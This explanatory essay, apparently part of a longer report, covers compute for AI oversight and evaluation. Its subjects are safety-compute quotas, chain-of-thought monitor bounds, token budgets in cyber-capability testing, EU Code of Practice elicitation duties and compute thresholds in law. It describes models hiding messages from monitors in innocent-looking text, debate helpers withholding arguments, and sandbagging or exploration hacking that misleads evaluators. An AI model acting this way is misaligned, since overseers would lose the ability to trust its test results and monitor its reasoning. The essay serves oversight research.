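Several proposals would make the share of compute spent on safety compulsory, or at least verifiable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to log every task its processors perform, with monitoring as a separate category, and let auditors check the log. In their example, research on making models more capable falls from 66% of compute to 20%. They think a basic audit would be too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That is accurate enough to confirm such a cut, but a false report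 about a safety share of a few per cent might go unnoticed.

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, proposes a share that starts at a fixed level of AI capability, as measured by an index on which Astra scores 169. The 25% comes from nuclear power plants, where safety takes up roughly 20 to 30% of capital costs. The comparison shows that an industry can bear such a cost, but not that a quarter is the right share for AI.

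Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to compare taking the extra compute from customers with taking it from research on more capable models. Cutting capability research also delays new capabilities, which gives safety research more time but postpones the benefits to customers. Taking more compute from customers early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. Rules that also cut capability research lower it by at most one more percentage point at the same budget.

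These figures depend on the assumption that more safety compute produces knowledge that makes AI less dangerous. For debate, this assumption is plausible for experiments nobody has yet run at scale, such as training a strong model to hide flaws in its arguments. Compute would help less with problems such as systematic errors in human judgement. Gan also finds that committing to a fixed share early, before anyone knows how well safety research will work, has little downside unless that research also makes models more capable.

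### Equal compute without equal skill

Requiring the overseer to have at least as much compute as the system it checks would be a poor test of whether oversight is adequate, because two models with the same budget can differ in training data, knowledge and how well they use their time. UK AISI found that newer models gain more from extra inference compute, so a newer system could benefit more from the same budget than an older overseer.

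Some errors also don't shrink when the overseer gets more compute. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) considers a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and tries to predict something about its output, such as whether it will cheat. The paper compares this monitor with an ideal one that interprets the reasoning perfectly. If $\delta$ is the average distance between their predictions, measured by a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, their accuracies differ by at most

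$$\sqrt{2\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.02$, the real monitor is at most 20 percentage points less accurate than the ideal one. Halving that limit requires cutting $\delta$ to a quarter of its value.

The distance has two sources. The elicitation gap arises when the monitor fails to make good use of what it understands, and a larger model or more inference compute can reduce it. The information gap arises when the monitor misunderstands how the system's reasoning leads to its output. This gap can become the main problem if the system hides messages in innocent-looking text. A monitor without the code might reread the text many times without decoding the message.

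Using a copy of the system to monitor it removes the information gap, because the copy interprets the text the same way. This is one reason to build the honest side's helpers from the same model as the system. In the safety case, the agent also plays both sides of the debate during training.

A copy of the adversary used as a helper may share its blind spots or its reason to deceive. Debate rewards each side for exposing the other's errors, but this doesn't help if both copies miss the same flaw or hold back the arguments that would expose it. A helper from a different model family might notice what the copies miss, but it would be more likely to misread their reasoning. A developer could choose between the two types of helper better by measuring how often each finds faults that researchers have planted than by comparing their compute budgets.

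## Whether evaluators need budgets that match the model they test

To learn whether a model could break into a company's network, an evaluator has to let the model try, and has to pay for every token it uses. If the evaluator stops after 2 million tokens, a criminal who pays for 50 million may break in using a model that failed the test. The compute gap here is between the evaluator and the people who will later use the model.

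Developers can spend far more than outside testers. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. An evaluator would need much less than that total, because no single task uses anything close to it.

### Scores at small and large budgets

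McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI more tokens than testers usually allow. The table shows the average gain on five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual token limit | Expanded limit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
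| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench, command-line work | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench, medical questions | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software benchmarks gained little because their usual limits are already high. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from a lower starting point of 1 million tokens to 10 million improved software scores by about 25%. In medicine, 16,000 tokens were enough. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain, since 11.7 points on 12 tasks is only one or two extra solutions per model.

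A model could submit up to 999 answers, and a task counted as solved if any was right. In half the runs, the model also learned whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. This scoring suits hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked. It suits medical advice less well, because a patient can't tell which of several answers is the good one. On HealthBench, models often found a correct answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

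Hacking tests with larger budgets revealed more hidden ability. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests, run with the security company Irregular, that used budgets of up to 50 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues also looked at ten models on 71 tasks that required finding a hidden string in a computer system. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens.

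A longer exercise, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated attacks, one with 32 steps and one with 7, and found that extra compute helped at every budget tested. In the later data that McFadyen and colleagues used, the strongest model's progress on The Last Ones leveled off, but only after it had completed most of the steps.

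### What a tenfold gap hides

On UK AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds $b$ points, an evaluator with budget $B_e$ underestimates the success of a user with budget $B_u$ by

$$b \log_2 \frac{B_u}{B_e}.$$

UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over about 4.6 doublings, so $b$ is roughly 5.4 points per doubling. An evaluator with a tenth of the attacker's budget would then underestimate the attacker's success rate by about 18 points.

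If this relationship always held, evaluators could measure the slope with shorter runs and extrapolate, without needing to match anyone's budget. UK AISI is developing methods for this. But if a task takes at least 30 million tokens, every smaller budget gives a score of zero, and there is no slope to measure. The pattern may also differ in other fields. UK AISI cites results from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, which suggest that extra tokens may not keep helping on all software tasks.

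Evaluators can partly predict from a task's length whether a budget is too small. Across hacking and software tasks, the fewest tokens any model used to succeed grew roughly as the human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

The token budget affects a common measure of progress, the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a given reliability. For the strongest models on UK AISI's hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon at 80% reliability from about 2 hours to 14. The higher figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours. The trend for models released over the past year was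 also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, enough to shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

UK AISI has nevertheless kept the 2.5-million limit for its published trend. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that it did so to keep results comparable and because success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a horizon. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the longest tasks even within the limit. For models like these, evaluators need harder tasks more urgently than larger budgets.

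### What a large test costs

With a limit of 50 million tokens, UK AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average, and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600 per model, which even a small organisation could afford.

Longer tasks cost much more. On Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, where a model has to rebuild an existing program from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. At $60 for 50 million tokens, a billion-token attempt would cost $1,200. Five attempts at each of 100 such tasks would cost an evaluator $600,000 for each new model.

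Irregular suggests choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for most tasks, falls as more attempts succeed, and rises again once extra tokens mainly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible estimate of what an attacker looking for value would spend. It is less reliable for a government or criminal group that needs to get into one particular network and doesn't mind overpaying.

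### When the model isn't trying

A larger budget helps only if the model uses it, and a model could deliberately underperform, or sandbag, for example through exploration hacking. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* still lists as open questions whether exploration hacking happens in practice and how to detect it.

Sandbagging could mislead an evaluator who judges a budget by how a model's scores rise with compute. UK AISI wants to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra compute has stopped helping a model solve harder tasks. But a model that is holding back would also stop improving, perhaps quite early. The evaluator would then conclude that the budget was large enough, but even a budget a hundred times larger would have given the same misleading score.

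### What the rules ask of evaluators

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers both small budgets and sandbagging. The Code is voluntary, and developers can comply with the AI Act in other ways. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

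Under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to the most advanced models, developers should consider the computing resources available at inference time when they assess risk. Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers must use at least state-of-the-art methods that reduce both under-elicitation and deception by the model. These methods must match the capabilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. One example given is adjusting inference compute.

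This rule bases the test budget on the resources of people who might misuse the model, rather than on what its developer could spend. A lone criminal with $1,000 could make about 100 attempts at UK AISI's average price. A government's hacking unit could make thousands of times more. The rule doesn't specify a number of tokens, so the budget depends heavily on which misuser the developer has in mind.

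Developers can also run lighter tests between full assessments, for instance whenever training or inference compute passes a chosen point. These tests don't have to meet the standards of Appendix 3, so an inexpensive automated test is acceptable as an early warning. The developer still has to do a full assessment before releasing the model.

METR (2025) has drafted a sample of the safety framework that the Code asks developers to write. It combines state-of-the-art elicitation with safety margins and adequate resources. A margin can make up for a limited budget if the evaluator knows how steeply the success rate rises with budget. In the example of the tenfold gap, a developer that would act at a 50% success rate could instead act when the test shows 32%.

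The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers disclose about elicitation. It found reports of flexible token limits in hacking tests. In some tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, developers also gave results for five attempts, counting one success as a pass. Allowing five attempts makes a large difference, since a model that succeeds in 20% of single attempts succeeds at least once in five attempts 67% of the time.

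UK AISI found in March 2026 that some organisations disclosed their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, but that the practice wasn't consistent. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of scores against budget instead of one score, and comparing old and new models at equal budgets. The curve shows what almost anyone could do with the model on a small budget and what a rich user could do on a large one.

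### Access that money doesn't buy

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires developers to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to the article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer is exempt only if its model is similarly safe to one that already complies or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Because of the second exemption, a shortage of well-equipped evaluators weakens the requirement.

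Regulators are also short of staff. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter wanted the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and to pay enough to compete for technical staff.

Outside evaluators who are given access to a company may not be able to share what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removal. Much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

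Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This would help with sandbagging in a way that a larger token budget can't, because the evaluators could look at internal systems and data as well as test scores.

### Training compute as a threshold

Regulators use training compute to decide which models need the closest scrutiny. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of $10^{26}$. According to the National Law Review, the law covers anyone who has trained such a model or started to, and it places the heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

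A threshold of this kind is practical because it can apply from the first day of training, when there is no finished model to test. It also spares small companies. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* credits the two Californian thresholds with giving the law a clear and narrow scope.

But compute doesn't track danger closely. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that SB 53 wouldn't cover what were then DeepSeek's latest models, although an American government institute had found them much easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. More efficient algorithms could also give dangerous abilities to models below the law's compute threshold. The law therefore requires a report each year, starting in 2027, on whether to change its thresholds.

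That has already happened to some extent. In December 2026, Kaplan revealed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) passes on a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there notes that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than $10^{26}$ operations. One model above that level is enough to bring the company under SB 53, but many of its other models would fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model.

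The European threshold of $10^{25}$ operations may cover too many models. The experts behind the safety chapter had expected the strictest duties to apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise it or consider other criteria, including capability.

Kaplan also writes that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high. Days earlier, the former White House adviser David Sacks had objected to a proposed American threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOPs because it could burden smaller developers. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he placed the threshold about 100 times below leading models. For most of the 2026 Claude models, the true factor is less than 10. An auditor with access to a company's records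 may find compute easy to verify, but outsiders evidently estimate it poorly.

Outside evaluators are also at a disadvantage when the developer has better algorithms that it hasn't published. An evaluator that trained its own checking model with the same compute as the developer would probably still end up with a weaker model than the developer's.

### Measuring ability directly

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposes measuring models by pretraining loss, which, unlike compute, reflects better algorithms. Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting text before reinforcement learning begins. Companies would agree on limits for loss and other measurements, and wouldn't cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers this much better than measuring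 compute alone, because more efficient use of compute drives much of the acceleration in AI research.

Kaplan objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives his examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss alone could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which carries its own alignment risks. Anthropic would prefer to measure what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models they do.

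Indexes based on test results show changes that pretraining measures miss. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics, driven by models trained to reason before they answer.

The size of a gap on such an index is harder to interpret. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. In UK AISI's results, for example, one recent model had a time horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens, and the strongest models had about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the horizons were 4 hours and 14 hours. The gap grew more than sevenfold in hours, but the ratio rose only from 3 to 3.5.

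Even a perfect measure of general ability wouldn't show how well an overseer handles a particular task, because the same gap in ability affected overseers differently in each of the games that Engels and colleagues studied.
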